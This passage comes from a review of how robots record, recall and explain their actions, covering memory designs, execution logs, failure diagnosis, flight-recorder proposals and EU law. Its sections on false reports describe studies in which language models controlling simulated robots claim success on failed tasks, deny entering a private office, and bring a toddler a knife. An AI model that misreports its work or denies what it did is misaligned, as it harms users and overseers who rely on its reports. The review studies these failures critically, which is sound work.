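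The paper calls this reasoning verifiable because, during training, a second copy of the model has to use the same vectors to predict the right movements. This makes the first copy less likely to encode its reasoning in a form that only it can use. The test shows that another copy of the model can use the vectors, but a person can't read them.

An engineer who wanted to know why such a robot went to the dishwasher would have to study its internal activity, as with any other learned policy. A developer could train another network to translate the vectors into sentences, but the translation might be as plausible and unreliable as any other text. To test it, the developer would have to change the part of the vectors translated as "the door is closed" and see whether the robot went to the table instead.

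## How can a robot explain hours or weeks of activity?

A sentence that a robot writes before it moves can help someone nearby, but it is useless a week later unless the robot has saved it. Suppose a porter tells the hospital robot on Monday that the lift is out of order, so the robot starts taking a long ramp to the upper ward. Engineers repair the lift on Wednesday, but the robot doesn't find out until Friday morning. That afternoon, a nurse asks why Thursday's medicine came so late.

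The cause is something the robot heard three days before the delivery, so a search through Thursday's records won't find it. The robot also has to answer from what it believed on Thursday. If its software looks up its current beliefs instead, it will find that the lift works, and the trip up the ramp will seem to have no reason.

Goals change too. The robot might have turned round halfway up the ramp because another ward sent an urgent request, which the ward then cancelled. In that case, neither the request nor the plan for meeting it will still be active on Friday, but nobody can make sense of the U-turn without them.

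The 2026 review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* points out that many explanations of a robot's decisions draw on its knowledge of the present, but people may ask about past actions. Love and colleagues' method can trace a decision back through earlier snapshots, but only if the robot still has them. A robot that works for months can't keep everything, and a listener wouldn't want to hear it all.

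### Reporting what the robot believed at the time

To explain Thursday's trip, the robot needs a memory that keeps old beliefs after new ones replace them. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes such a memory, ObsMem, for a simulated household robot. ObsMem keeps separate records of events, the state of the world, how reliable each belief is, and commitments such as reminders.

ObsMem stores an event only if the robot was in a position to observe it. This matters for explanations because a robot can't have acted on something it had no way of knowing. ObsMem also marks whether the robot observed a fact itself or heard it from someone. If Bob says that his laptop is on the sofa, the memory stores his report, which is weaker evidence than seeing the laptop there.

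When a fact changes, the old version stays in a time-stamped history. Let H(*i*, *a*) be the history for attribute *a* of object *i*, such as the condition of the lift. The current value is the newest entry:

current value = the entry in H(*i*, *a*) with the latest time

To find what the robot believed on Thursday, the software can apply the same rule to entries from Thursday or earlier. It will find Monday's report that the lift was out of order, not Friday's discovery that it worked.

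Fixed rules then label each belief. A belief is fresh if the robot observed the fact itself and nothing has happened since that might have changed it. It is stale if the robot only heard about the fact or if something might have changed it, uncertain if several such things have happened, and contradicted if the robot has evidence against it. The belief about the lift was already stale on Monday because the robot had only heard it from a porter. The robot could tell the nurse, "A porter told me on Monday that the lift was out of order, and I hadn't checked." This is a better answer than "The lift was out of order", which was false by Thursday.

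### Choosing how much to tell

The nurse wants one sentence, while an engineer may want an account of the whole trip. In *Verbalization*, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) set out three choices a robot makes when it describes a route. Abstraction is the vocabulary it uses, which ranges from map coordinates, through distances and turns, to named rooms and corridors. Locality is the part of the route it covers, which can be all of it, one floor or building, or the area around a landmark. Specificity is how much detail it gives about that part, from a single overview to a description of every stretch.

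Their algorithm chooses a vocabulary, labels the route with it, keeps only the part the listener cares about and splits that part into segments. It then fills in a sentence template for each segment and joins the sentences with "then".

In one example, a robot travels between two offices on different floors. Its detailed account names the starting office, a corridor, the elevator, a bridge, the kitchen, another corridor and the final office. Its short account, for someone who walked with the robot on the upper floor, is "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

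The algorithm has four levels of abstraction and three each of locality and specificity, so it can describe a route in 36 ways. Rosenthal and colleagues generated all 36 descriptions for each of 24 routes. Detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and overviews averaged between 10 and 18. The settings do change the length, but nobody tested whether listeners got the version they needed.

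The paper mentions an office worker who wants to know why the robot was late. None of the 36 versions would explain this. A version that includes times might show which stretch was slow, but the algorithm describes the route and has no access to the robot's reasons for choosing it.

Reasons can appear at any level of detail if the software has them. The hospital robot could describe its late delivery in two ways:

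- **Short:** "The medicine was 15 minutes late because I took the ramp instead of the lift."
- **Detailed:** "I left the pharmacy at 14:02. A porter had told me on Monday that the lift was out of order, so I took the ramp. A bed blocked it for four minutes. I reached the ward at 14:25, and the medicine was due at 14:10."

The nurse probably wants the short version, but it attributes the whole delay to the ramp, including the four minutes the robot spent waiting for the bed to move. Shortening an account can change what the listener thinks caused the events.

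A robot that talks as it works also has to avoid repeating itself. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes a system that keeps a history of what it has told the user so that it can leave those things out. The system has three settings. In the first, the robot mentions only what needs the user's attention. In the second, it summarises what it observes and plans, without numbers or part names. In the third, it includes every detail for debugging.

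### A memory arranged as a tree

To describe what it did last Thursday, a robot first has to find the relevant records. In *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) use a tree of summaries to find them, which they tested on the humanoid robot ARMAR-7. Their work builds on a system from *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (2024).

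The bottom of the tree holds raw observations, including camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, its current action and goal, and anything it says. The next level lists the objects in each scene. Above that, the software groups scenes into events and events into goals. A language model then groups the goals into larger activities and writes a summary of each, until one summary covers the robot's whole history.

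In one example, a simulated robot opens a microwave, puts a potato inside, closes the door and turns the microwave on. The model summarises these steps as one group. When the robot turns the microwave off, the model adds that step to the group and rewrites the summary as "I cooked Potato_4 in the microwave".

To answer a question, a language model starts with the top summaries and opens the ones that look relevant, then the entries beneath them, until it has an answer. For a question about Thursday's delivery, it might open the summary of the week, then those of Thursday, the afternoon and the trip, so it doesn't have to read about every other delivery.

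The 2024 system built its tree from a complete recording. The new one updates the tree as the robot works, which is harder because the meaning of an action may become clear only later. A request that looks like a new task may turn out to be part of the previous one. Language models also handle gaps in time poorly. If someone switches a robot off overnight, it will be in the same place the next morning, and the model might treat the two days as one activity. The software therefore separates events that are far apart in time before the model groups them.

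### How a question about lost keys changes the memory

Even a well-organised tree keeps growing, so Bärmann and colleagues give every entry an expiry time:

expiry = end of the event + *L* × *g*

*L* is the default lifetime for that level of the tree, such as 15 minutes for a raw observation or a day for a goal. The factor *g* is 1 for goals and the levels below them, and doubles with each level above goals, so broad summaries last longer than details.

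When an entry expires, a language model reads it along with a list of rules about what matters to the user. It then gives the entry a relevance score, α, which extends its life:

new expiry = old expiry + α × *L*

If α is 0, the software deletes the entry. The model can also choose to keep an entry forever. A deleted entry leaves a marker with its time span and the first line of its summary, but the model that answers questions can't read that line.

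Suppose a household robot tidies the kitchen table at 9:00 on a Monday and puts its owner's keys in a drawer. The entry for this goal expires at 9:00 on Tuesday. That night, the model finds no rule about keys and scores the entry 0, so the software deletes it. On Wednesday, the owner asks where the keys are, and the robot replies that it no longer has the details. The owner says, "You should always remember where you put my keys," and a language model turns this into a rule.

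The next Monday, the robot puts the keys in the drawer again. Because of the rule, the model now mentions the keys and the drawer in its summary, and on Tuesday night it gives the entry a score of 7. The entry now lasts another seven days, so on Wednesday the robot can tell the owner to look in the drawer.

The same score preserves the raw observation of the keys in the drawer for only seven times 15 minutes, or an hour and three-quarters. If the software doesn't check until night, it will delete the observation anyway. The robot would then have a sentence about the keys but no image to check it against.

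The robot keeps only the details its rules cover. One rule in the ARMAR-7 tests requires the model to keep the exact time when the robot comes across a valuable item such as keys. The rule doesn't cover where the item was or why the robot moved it. The rules are in plain language, so a user can read and correct them. Bärmann and colleagues warn that the model can delete rules by mistake or add things the user never said, and that people who share a robot may disagree about what matters.

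### What forgetting saved and what it cost

Bärmann and colleagues tested this by asking about similar events in two rounds. They timed the first question so that the details had already expired. After each answer, right or wrong, they gave the robot feedback that it should always remember that kind of event. Later, a similar event happened and they asked about that one.

The main simulated test used histories made from five household episodes. The table shows the share of fully correct answers, the number of goal entries and higher summaries left at the end, and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) used in answering.

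| Memory | Correct, round 1 | Correct, round 2 | Entries left | Tokens for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting with learned rules | 20% | 34% | 52 | 9,400 |
| Forgetting by age alone | 18% | 16% | 43 | 8,300 |
| Same kind of tree, no forgetting | 48% | 28% | 132 | 9,100 |
| Tree built only when someone asks, no forgetting | 58% | 44% | 95 | 14,600 |
| List of goals without a tree, no forgetting | 54% | 58% | Not given | 9,800 |

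The paper's main claims are that the system uses 45% less memory and 35% less computation per question than a tree built only when someone asks, and that accuracy rises by 70% in the second round. That rise is from 20% to 34%, so the robot still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong or only partly right.

Most of the saving in computation seems to come from building the tree in advance. The system kept 60% fewer entries than the same kind of tree without forgetting, but used slightly more tokens to answer. It also needs more computation overall, because a language model has to process every new observation and evaluate every expired entry. The robot can do that work while it is moving or overnight, when nobody is waiting for an answer.

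Forgetting cut first-round accuracy from 48% to 20%. The test guaranteed that the details had expired, so this shows what happens when someone asks about something the robot had no reason to keep, but not how often that would happen in a real home. The second round is more encouraging, because the learned rules improved while forgetting by age alone didn't. However, the test assumed a user who gives clear feedback after every answer.

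With 25 episodes, the results were weaker. The full system rose from 14% to 20% correct, but a version that couldn't learn from feedback scored 22% in the second round. The plain list scored 72%, but used 37,000 tokens compared with the full system's 10,200. Bärmann and colleagues argue that a list becomes impractical as the history grows. That must be true eventually, but current language models can easily process 37,000 tokens, so at this scale a robot would do better to keep everything.

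The tests on ARMAR-7 used 35 recordings totalling 20.5 hours, combined into longer histories with 50 pairs of questions. With forgetting, correct answers rose from 12% (six questions) in the first round to 20% (ten) in the second, and answers that were at least partly correct rose from 24% to 48%. With the same kind of tree but no forgetting, correct answers fell from 36% to 22%, perhaps because the model had more entries to confuse. A tree built only when someone asked a question did best, with 44% correct in the second round according to the results table, although the text says its performance fell.

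Most of the full system's errors happened because it missed information in the tree while searching it. At least some of the work in these tests used Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, so a better language model might fix many of these errors, but it couldn't recover information that the software has deleted.

### Asking while the robot is working

Bärmann and colleagues also ran the system live on ARMAR-7 for several weeks. New events took an average of 47 seconds to reach the tree, ranging from 3 seconds when little was happening to 7.2 minutes during busy periods. The robot could answer questions without waiting for these updates because it used the latest finished version of the tree.

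The researchers consider these delays manageable because most questions to such a memory concern the more distant past. That is reasonable when someone asks about lost keys, but not when someone in the kitchen asks why the robot has just gone to the dishwasher. The tree may not include that trip until the robot has finished loading the cups. To answer questions about the last minute, a robot needs direct access to its current goals and beliefs, as well as a searchable memory for events from last week.

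### Keeping the surprising moments

Rules learned from feedback can't help with the first question about a new kind of event. *Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026) instead has the robot choose what to store by measuring how much each moment differs from what came just before.

Their software uses V-JEPA 2, a neural network trained on a large amount of video, to turn the latest 64 camera frames into a list of 1,024 numbers. It compares each number with its recent average:

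surprise = average of |new value − recent mean| / recent standard deviation

For example, if one number has averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 2 and is now 16, it contributes a value of 3. When the overall score peaks well above its usual level, the robot stores eight frames from around that moment. Using these numbers instead of raw pixels helps the software ignore changes such as rustling leaves.

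The researchers added these stored moments to an existing robot memory that maps objects and places over time. They tested it on seven long recordings from a robot travelling around a university campus, and compared storing surprising moments with storing the same number at regular intervals or at random.

| Memory | Accuracy | Error in position | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map alone | 71.1% | 41.8 m | 1.79 min |
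| Map and regular moments | 76.1% | 40.3 m | 1.94 min |
| Map and random moments | 76.1% | 41.3 m | 1.97 min |
| Map and surprising moments | 79.6% | 36.6 m | 1.51 min |

The robot stored only 1.7% of its frames, and answering took 13% more tokens. Storing images from random moments also raised accuracy by five percentage points, so more than half of the gain came from having any stored images at all. Choosing images by surprise made a clearer difference for questions about time, where images from regular or random moments made the errors worse.

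One test question is about the colour of the hat worn by a person who opened a door for the robot. The software stored this event because it was sudden, and the hat was in the images. But the reason for a robot's action is often something that hasn't changed. A dishwasher door that has been closed all morning produces no peak, even if it is the reason for the kitchen robot's detour. The detour may surprise a person even though the robot's camera records nothing unusual.

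### Twenty-four hours in an office

The robot company AgiBot combines selective storage with a way to reinterpret old images. In *Learning to Live* (2026), its researchers used 24 hours of video from a robot in an office building, recorded on 21 and 22 October. A small model checked the video for new events, and 256 short periods remained after a further filter. A larger model described these periods and linked the people, objects and places in them. The resulting memory held 1,296 images with their times and descriptions.

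Keeping the images lets the robot answer questions its designers didn't expect. If nobody thought to record room numbers, for instance, software can read them from the images later. In a separate test with 618 questions about everyday videos, choosing moments this way also worked better than taking frames at regular intervals. When the answering model had only the written descriptions, it got 60.5% of the questions right with the chosen moments and 46.5% with the regular frames.

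The researchers asked six questions about the robot's day, three times each. At 12:30, for example, a man asked where the robot had last seen his jacket. The robot named a chair in the pantry, where it had recorded the jacket at about 12:18, and showed the image. The man later came back for the jacket, so the software had to answer from what the robot knew at 12:30. The researchers also asked who owned two cups in a meeting room. The robot linked the green cup to a man who had brought it in, but said that the black one had been there before the meeting and that it didn't know the owner.

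The system scored 29.5 out of 30. A general coding agent with the same answering model scored 24 when it had the raw video and 28.5 when it also had the finished memory. The test had only six questions, so the one-point difference is weak evidence of better accuracy. The difference in speed is more convincing. The system took 81 seconds per answer, compared with 555 for the coding agent that had the memory. But 81 seconds is still a long wait in conversation, and it doesn't include the time needed to build the memory, which the researchers created afterwards from the recording.

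### What happened, but not why

The six questions were about who owned or carried something, where it was, and when people came and went. None was about why the robot did anything, so a camera pushed round the building on a trolley would probably have produced similar answers.

Other tests have the same gap. *RAVEN* (2026) has 273 questions on objects, spatial relations, recall and reasoning. Some are about tour videos in which no robot made any decisions. *BetaMem* (2026) uses a test that covers records of people and objects, events, habits, relationships and tasks. Bärmann and colleagues' simulated questions are about past observations and actions.

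Zhang and colleagues come closer. In one of their examples, Bob sets the coffee timer to 4:00 by mistake, and the robot changes it to 7:00, his usual weekday time. The test question is what the two times were. Bob might well ask why the robot changed his timer, and the same history contains the answer, since the robot knew his routine. The test could have included that question with little extra work.

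Wachowiak and colleagues collected 190 "why" questions but only 26 about when something happened or would happen. All of these questions concerned short tasks, and someone who has lived with a robot for a month may care more about dates. But a robot that scores well on recalling events may still be unable to explain its decisions, which Langley and colleagues require.

A robot also needs different records to explain events than to recall them. In the microwave example, the robot stored the person's request to cook some potato slices with an earlier entry, which the model had summarised as "I picked up a potato". If the software deletes the details of that entry, the robot can still say that it cooked a potato, but it may not be able to say that someone asked it to.

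Sometimes a robot can't explain a failure because it never recorded the reason. During the live trial, a user asked ARMAR-7 whether it had reached the fridge, and it said that it hadn't. When the user asked why, the robot first gave a confused answer, then said that its navigation had stopped early and that the history contained no specific reason. A rule about remembering failures wouldn't have helped, because such rules can only preserve what the robot has recorded.

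A robot with explicit plans could avoid much of this by saving a short note with each important decision. The note would list the options the robot considered, the beliefs that ruled some of them out, where those beliefs came from, and why it preferred the option it chose. For Thursday's delivery, the note would be a few lines of text, far smaller than eight camera frames. The software would also have to keep the note as long as it keeps the summary of the trip.

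A learned policy has no list of options to save, so its developers could instead store what the robot observed and the exact version of the policy that was running. An engineer could then rerun the decision with the lift marked as working, much as Debrief reran a simulated pilot's decisions. If the developers update the policy every week and delete the old versions, the engineer can't do this, no matter how many images the robot has kept.

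## Are a robot's reports of what it did true?

A robot that has kept good records still needs software to turn them into an answer. In many recent systems, a language model writes the answer after the robot has acted. This report can't have influenced the action, unlike the reasoning that some robot models write before the robot moves. Whether the report is true depends on which records the language model received and how it used them.

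### From log to answer

An execution log is a time-stamped record of a robot's observations, decisions, commands and outcomes. Each part of the robot's software adds its own entries, so the navigation software might record a blocked route and the arm's software a failed grasp. Love and colleagues describe an earlier system in which a language model collects all of a robot's logs and answers questions about them. Because a long log may not fit into the model's input, other systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they first search for the entries most relevant to the question and give the model only those.

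Suppose the kitchen robot loads a white cup but leaves a blue one on the table because its gripper overheated and a safety circuit switched the gripper off. Nobody programmed that circuit to write to the log.

| Time | What happened | In the log? |
|---|---|---|
| 18:02 | The robot received the goal of loading the used cups | Yes |
| 18:03 | It opened the dishwasher door | Yes |
| 18:04 | It loaded the white cup | Yes |
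| 18:05 | It started to grasp the blue cup | Yes |
| 18:05 | The safety circuit switched off the gripper | No |
| 18:06 | The task ended | Yes |

When the owner asks about the blue cup, the model might output, "The dishwasher was full." That is a common reason for leaving a cup out, and nothing in the log contradicts it. The best answer these entries allow is "I started to grasp the blue cup, but my log doesn't show why I stopped."

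The model could also invent a reason when the entry exists but the search misses it. If the circuit had recorded "actuator 7 thermal cutoff", a search for entries about a blue cup might not have found it. The owner would hear the same false answer in both cases, but an engineer would have to fix different software in each.

### Where false reports come from

A false report can result from an error in the robot's sensors, its reasoning, or the model that writes the answer. For example, a robot might tell its owner, "I loaded the blue cup," when the cup isn't in the dishwasher.

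| Source of the error | What happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Perception error | The camera software mistook a blue bowl for the cup | Better object detection |
| Wrong inference | The robot opened its gripper over the rack and concluded that the cup was inside, but it had bounced onto the floor | Looking in the rack afterwards |
| Invented answer | The log had no entry about the blue cup, and the model filled the gap | Requiring a log entry for every claim |
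| Knowing falsehood | The model read an entry recording that the cup had broken, and reported success anyway | Checking the report against separate records |

A false report from software can reasonably be called "knowing" if the model had already identified the fact that the report contradicts. For example, the model might write in its reasoning that a cup is broken and then tell the owner that it loaded the cup. This evidence is imperfect because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines a model's output.

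### Claiming success after a failure

*From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) compared what language models reported with what a simulated household robot had done. A model controlled the robot, which had an arm on a wheeled base, by calling tools for looking around, moving, grabbing and placing. When the model considered a task finished, it called another tool to report a summary and a verdict of success or failure. The researchers then checked these reports against the true positions of the objects in the simulator.

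In the first task, the robot had to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard. In the second, it had to swap the mug and the cube. It could hold only one object at a time, so it needed a temporary place to put one of them. The last column of the table is the total number of failures implied by the success rates.

| Model | Cupboard task | Swapping task | Failed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% of 84 trials | 44.4% of 81 trials | 45 |
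| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% of 18 trials | 100% of 16 trials | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 80% of 400 trials | 66.2% of 320 trials | About 188 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% of 311 trials | 75.5% of 306 trials | 75 |

DeepSeek V3.1 claimed success in every trial, including the 75 it failed. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also claimed success on tasks they had failed, and Shaji and colleagues concluded that the models tended to overestimate their performance significantly. Claude 4 Sonnet made no false claims of success, but it failed none of its 34 trials, so they don't show whether it would have admitted a failure.

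Wrong inferences are a likely cause of these false reports. The system had no separate database of object positions, so the model had to keep track of every move itself. It could have looked around again before filing its report, but it didn't have to. Misread camera images can't be the cause, because the tool for looking around took the objects' positions directly from the simulator.

In some of the failed trials, the model refused to do the task. The robot attempted the swap only after finishing the cupboard task, and a model sometimes concluded that it had already done the swap when it hadn't started. The researchers counted a trial as failed if the model still refused after ten requests. In a home, the robot would tell its owner that the job was done although it hadn't moved.

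A false report can also mislead the robot later. The system saved each report in its episodic memory, labelled with the model's own judgement of whether it had succeeded, and the model could search these reports for advice. As reports accumulated, Qwen3 Coder became slightly worse at the swapping task. Shaji and colleagues suspect it was learning from failures labelled as successes, although they found no consistent effect of memory on success across the models.

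All four models date from 2025, and the researchers ran Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek V3.1 in compressed versions that may have performed worse than the originals. The objects also started in the same places every time, so hundreds of trials tested only two situations. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would make a false claim in a real home.

Shaji and colleagues recommend that a person or a separate model verify success before the system saves a report. That would catch many false claims whatever their cause, but the checker can be wrong too. *FailBench* (2026) examines how reliably vision-language models judge whether a robot has succeeded.

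### Denying what the robot did

Newer models are much more capable, but their reports can still be false. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested each of Anthropic's five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written versions, but did much worse when they controlled the robot.

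In one scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, despite knowing or suspecting that it had gone in. Each denial was either knowingly false or expressed more certainty than the model had. Poor perception can't fully explain the denials, because the model could have given an honest answer, such as "I think I may have gone into the office."

Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. This may explain other dangerous behaviour in the tests, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 bringing a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and may also have contributed to the denials. In a written hypothetical, a model can be told that the robot entered a private office, but when controlling a robot it has to work this out from what it observes. A model that is unsure what happened may be more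 likely to deny it.

The researchers designed these tests to surface failures, so the results don't estimate how often failures would happen in real use. The figure of 62 also comes from one model in one scenario. But it shows that a model that is honest in written tests may not be honest when it controls a robot, so a developer who ran only written tests could have missed the problem.

Someone who suspects that a robot has been in their private office can't settle the question by asking the robot again. They need access to a record that the language model can't edit, such as door sensor data or a position log.

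### What failed, why, and what to do next

When a robot admits a failure, people need to know what failed, why, and how to recover. In *REFLECT* (2023), Zeyi Liu, Arpit Bahety and Shuran Song had a language model answer these questions from a summary of the robot's experience.

According to Love and colleagues, the software builds that summary from the robot's plan, sound recordings and images that include depth. It turns the images into a scene graph, which lists objects and relations such as "cup on table". It then checks whether the robot achieved each subgoal. The software prompts the language model to explain what went wrong during execution if a subgoal failed, or what was wrong with the plan if every subgoal succeeded.

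If the kitchen robot drops a cup on the way to the dishwasher, it has failed a subgoal, so the explanation should be about the drop. If it loads every cup but leaves the door open because its plan had no step for closing it, every subgoal succeeded and the plan was at fault. Sound can reveal events the camera misses, such as a cup breaking behind the counter. The robot's joints and motors also provide evidence, and *ProTracer* (2026) uses such data to guide the diagnosis of failures.

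Later researchers trained models specifically on failures, which are scarce in robot data because most recordings show successful work. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) created failures by altering successful recordings from a simulator and from real robots, and had vision-language models write step-by-step reasoning about these failures. They used this data to train a model, also called Guardian, that checks both plans and their execution. It achieved the best results to date on three real-world test sets that were not used in training.

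Researchers who create a failure deliberately know its cause, but it may not resemble what goes wrong in practice. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) argues that the real-world training data used by Pacaud and colleagues is weak and misses failures that happen during execution. It also objects that earlier methods in general explain failures only coarsely and don't give the robot a corrected movement.

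*FailSafe* (2025) does supply corrections. Its software causes failures by shifting or rotating a robot's movement by a random amount, or by making the robot do nothing, and pairs each failure with an action that would recover from it. For example, it pairs "The gripper was too far left" with a movement that brings the gripper back to the right.

Researchers can also test an explanation when the robot tries to recover from a failure. If the robot reports that it dropped the cup because it gripped too near the rim, a lower grip should work better. One success wouldn't prove the explanation, since the original grip might also have worked on a second try. The robot would have to repeat both grips several times.

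Few researchers have measured on a large scale how well robots recover from failures. Liu, Zhang and Lu (2026) report in *LIBERO-RECOVER* that the best models now complete almost all the tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tests. They collected failures from leading models and built more than 2,000 scenarios at four levels. The robot has to repeat an action at the simplest level, adapt the action at the next, and restore an object or its surroundings to a usable state at the other two. These scenarios measure whether the robot can continue its task, so a robot could do well in them and still give the wrong reason for the failure.

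### Sending the question to the right component

Love and colleagues tested the explanations that HEXAR gave on a physical home robot. Each of the robot's five components, such as navigation or planning, has its own software explainer. When someone asks a question, HEXAR looks for a component that failed and passes the question to that component's explainer. If nothing failed, a language model chooses the explainer that best fits the question.

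The researchers created 20 situations by changing the robot's settings, placing obstacles in its way or giving it faulty plans, so they knew the cause of each problem. They ran each situation with three different instructions and asked three questions about each run, from "What happened?" to more specific ones such as "Why did it take you so long?" This gave 180 answers for each method.

The evaluation compared HEXAR with two other methods. One used a single language model that was given all the logs. The other ran all five explainers and used a language model to combine their answers. All three methods used the same small language model, phi4, wherever they needed one.

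| Method | Found the main cause | Included false information | Found the cause with nothing false | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| One model reading all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |
| All explainers combined | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |

The combined method usually found the cause but often added something false. In one situation, the robot couldn't move because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR gave only that reason, while the combined method falsely added that the robot had also planned its trip badly. Irrelevant information had given the language model more opportunities to make mistakes.

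HEXAR chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. In the other case, the plan had left out a trip to the living room, but HEXAR sent the question to the navigation explainer. That explainer replied that it didn't have enough information, which was unhelpful but much better than inventing an obstacle.

The 180 answers come from only 20 situations, so one difficult situation could change a score by up to five percentage points. Three of the researchers judged the answers, but they didn't know which method had produced each one and almost always agreed. The test also favoured HEXAR because every cause was in a component that had its own explainer. If the kitchen robot's safety circuit had no explainer and no log, HEXAR couldn't name it as the reason the robot abandoned the cup.

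Real failures can also involve several components. HEXAR automatically chooses the failed component, so it might report that navigation was blocked without mentioning that the planner had chosen a route known to be busy. The design allows several explainers to be combined, but this version always used one. A stronger language model might also make fewer mistakes when given the full logs.

### Grounding the answer in a knowledge base

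Another way to limit how much a language model makes up is to give it facts that other software has already derived. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them. The robot stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Plan X, is more expensive than, Plan Y". Logical rules derive these comparisons from recorded numbers.

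The researchers recorded 18 runs in which a robot arm and one person inspected trays of 12 solid-state drive cases for damage. For each run, the software recorded the duration, the number of inspections and how often the robot was unsure and left a case for the person. It used this last number as the run's cost.

The software also classifies each value as typical or atypical. It sorts the values and finds the shortest range that contains at least 68% of them. Suppose five runs took 10, 11, 11, 12 and 25 minutes. The range must contain at least four of these times, and the shortest one that does is 10 to 12 minutes, so 25 minutes is atypical. A run counts as typical only if its time, number of inspections and cost are all typical.

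Comparing every pair of runs produced 153 comparisons, each at three levels of detail. The original text, taken straight from the database, was short and easy to read at the least detailed level but averaged 1,789 words at the most detailed, which would take about 12 minutes to listen to. A language model with 20 billion parameters cut this average to 132 words, or about 55 seconds. Its versions were also much easier to read at the two more detailed levels, according to a formula based on word and sentence length.

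To check that the meaning had stayed the same, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared how often each word occurred in the two texts. Average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they describe as high fidelity. But a true sentence and a false one can contain exactly the same words, as in "Plan X took 28 minutes and Plan Y took 40" and "Plan X took 40 minutes and Plan Y took 28". A better test would be to turn each claim in the new text back into a subject, relation and object and look it up in the database.

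Even a report that matches the database perfectly may not be true. In this system, a run has a lower cost when the robot is unsure less often. A robot that confidently passed damaged cases would therefore have a low cost, and the explanation could correctly say that its run had a lower cost than a more careful one.

The knowledge base can establish that one run was slower than another and that this was unusual, but it can't explain why the run was slow because these comparisons don't include causes. Generating an answer took about 10 to 20 seconds, and the researchers haven't yet tested the explanations with users.

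### Records that outsiders can inspect

All these methods leave the robot's maker in control of both the records and the software that interprets them. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and the robot's internal state, so that investigators could work out how and why an accident happened.

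Continuous recording of a robot's sensing, movement and decisions would help in the private office case, since investigators could compare the robot's denial with its recorded position. Love and colleagues support such recording because it can also capture causes that the designer of an explanation system didn't anticipate.

A recorder's independence depends on its design. If the language model writes the entries, the recorder preserves the model's mistakes. If the manufacturer can edit the entries, or is the only one who can read them, an injured person still has to trust the manufacturer. The recorder should therefore take its data directly from the sensors and motors, protect it from later changes and store it in a documented format. Recordings from a home or hospital ward also contain a lot of private information, so someone has to decide who may open them and when.

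Even a complete recording may not show why a robot acted as it did. It could show that the kitchen robot's camera registered a closed door just before the robot turned towards the dishwasher, but not whether the robot turned because of the door.

Designers can use IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, to specify how transparent a robot should be. It sets separate levels, from 0 to 5, for groups including users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators. At level 3 for users, a person can ask for a brief explanation of what the robot has just done. At level 4, they can also ask what it would do in a given situation. Separate scales are useful because a robot can talk fluently to its owner and still keep no record that an investigator could use. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

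### What European law requires

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made using AI, but this right has little to do with a robot's movements. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about someone. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

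The right applies to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, except those that manage critical infrastructure. It also excludes systems that count as high-risk only because they are safety components of products such as machines.

Suppose a warehouse uses an AI system to evaluate its workers, partly from data its robots collect, and dismisses someone because of a low score. That person could ask for an explanation under Article 86. If one of the robots knocked the same person over, Article 86 wouldn't entitle them to learn why it turned left, because the collision isn't a decision the employer made about them using the system's output.

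As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the right to explanation in Article 86 would apply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for Annex III systems until as late as December 2027. The proposal covered the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, so the delay would leave few systems subject to Article 86 until those rules applied.

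The EU's Machinery Regulation comes closer to requiring explainable agency. It is due to apply from January 2027 and covers many robots, but not some household appliances. Where relevant, machines that operate with some autonomy and whose behaviour can evolve must be able to tell operators what they are going to do and why, in a form they can understand. The regulation also requires some safety software to record data about its decisions, which manufacturers must keep for a year.

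These duties leave gaps for someone who wants to know what a robot did. The duty to communicate covers planned actions rather than past ones, and it protects operators, so a nurse in the corridor may not benefit. National authorities can request the recorded safety data to check that a machine complies with the rules, but the regulation gives an injured person no direct right to that data. The regulation also sets no test for whether the reason a machine gives is the one that produced its behaviour.

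## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

The Machinery Regulation's duty to explain is worthwhile only if explanations help operators work more safely or make better decisions. Researchers can test this, but they more often measure whether people like an explanation and trust the robot afterwards, which is easier.

### What studies measure

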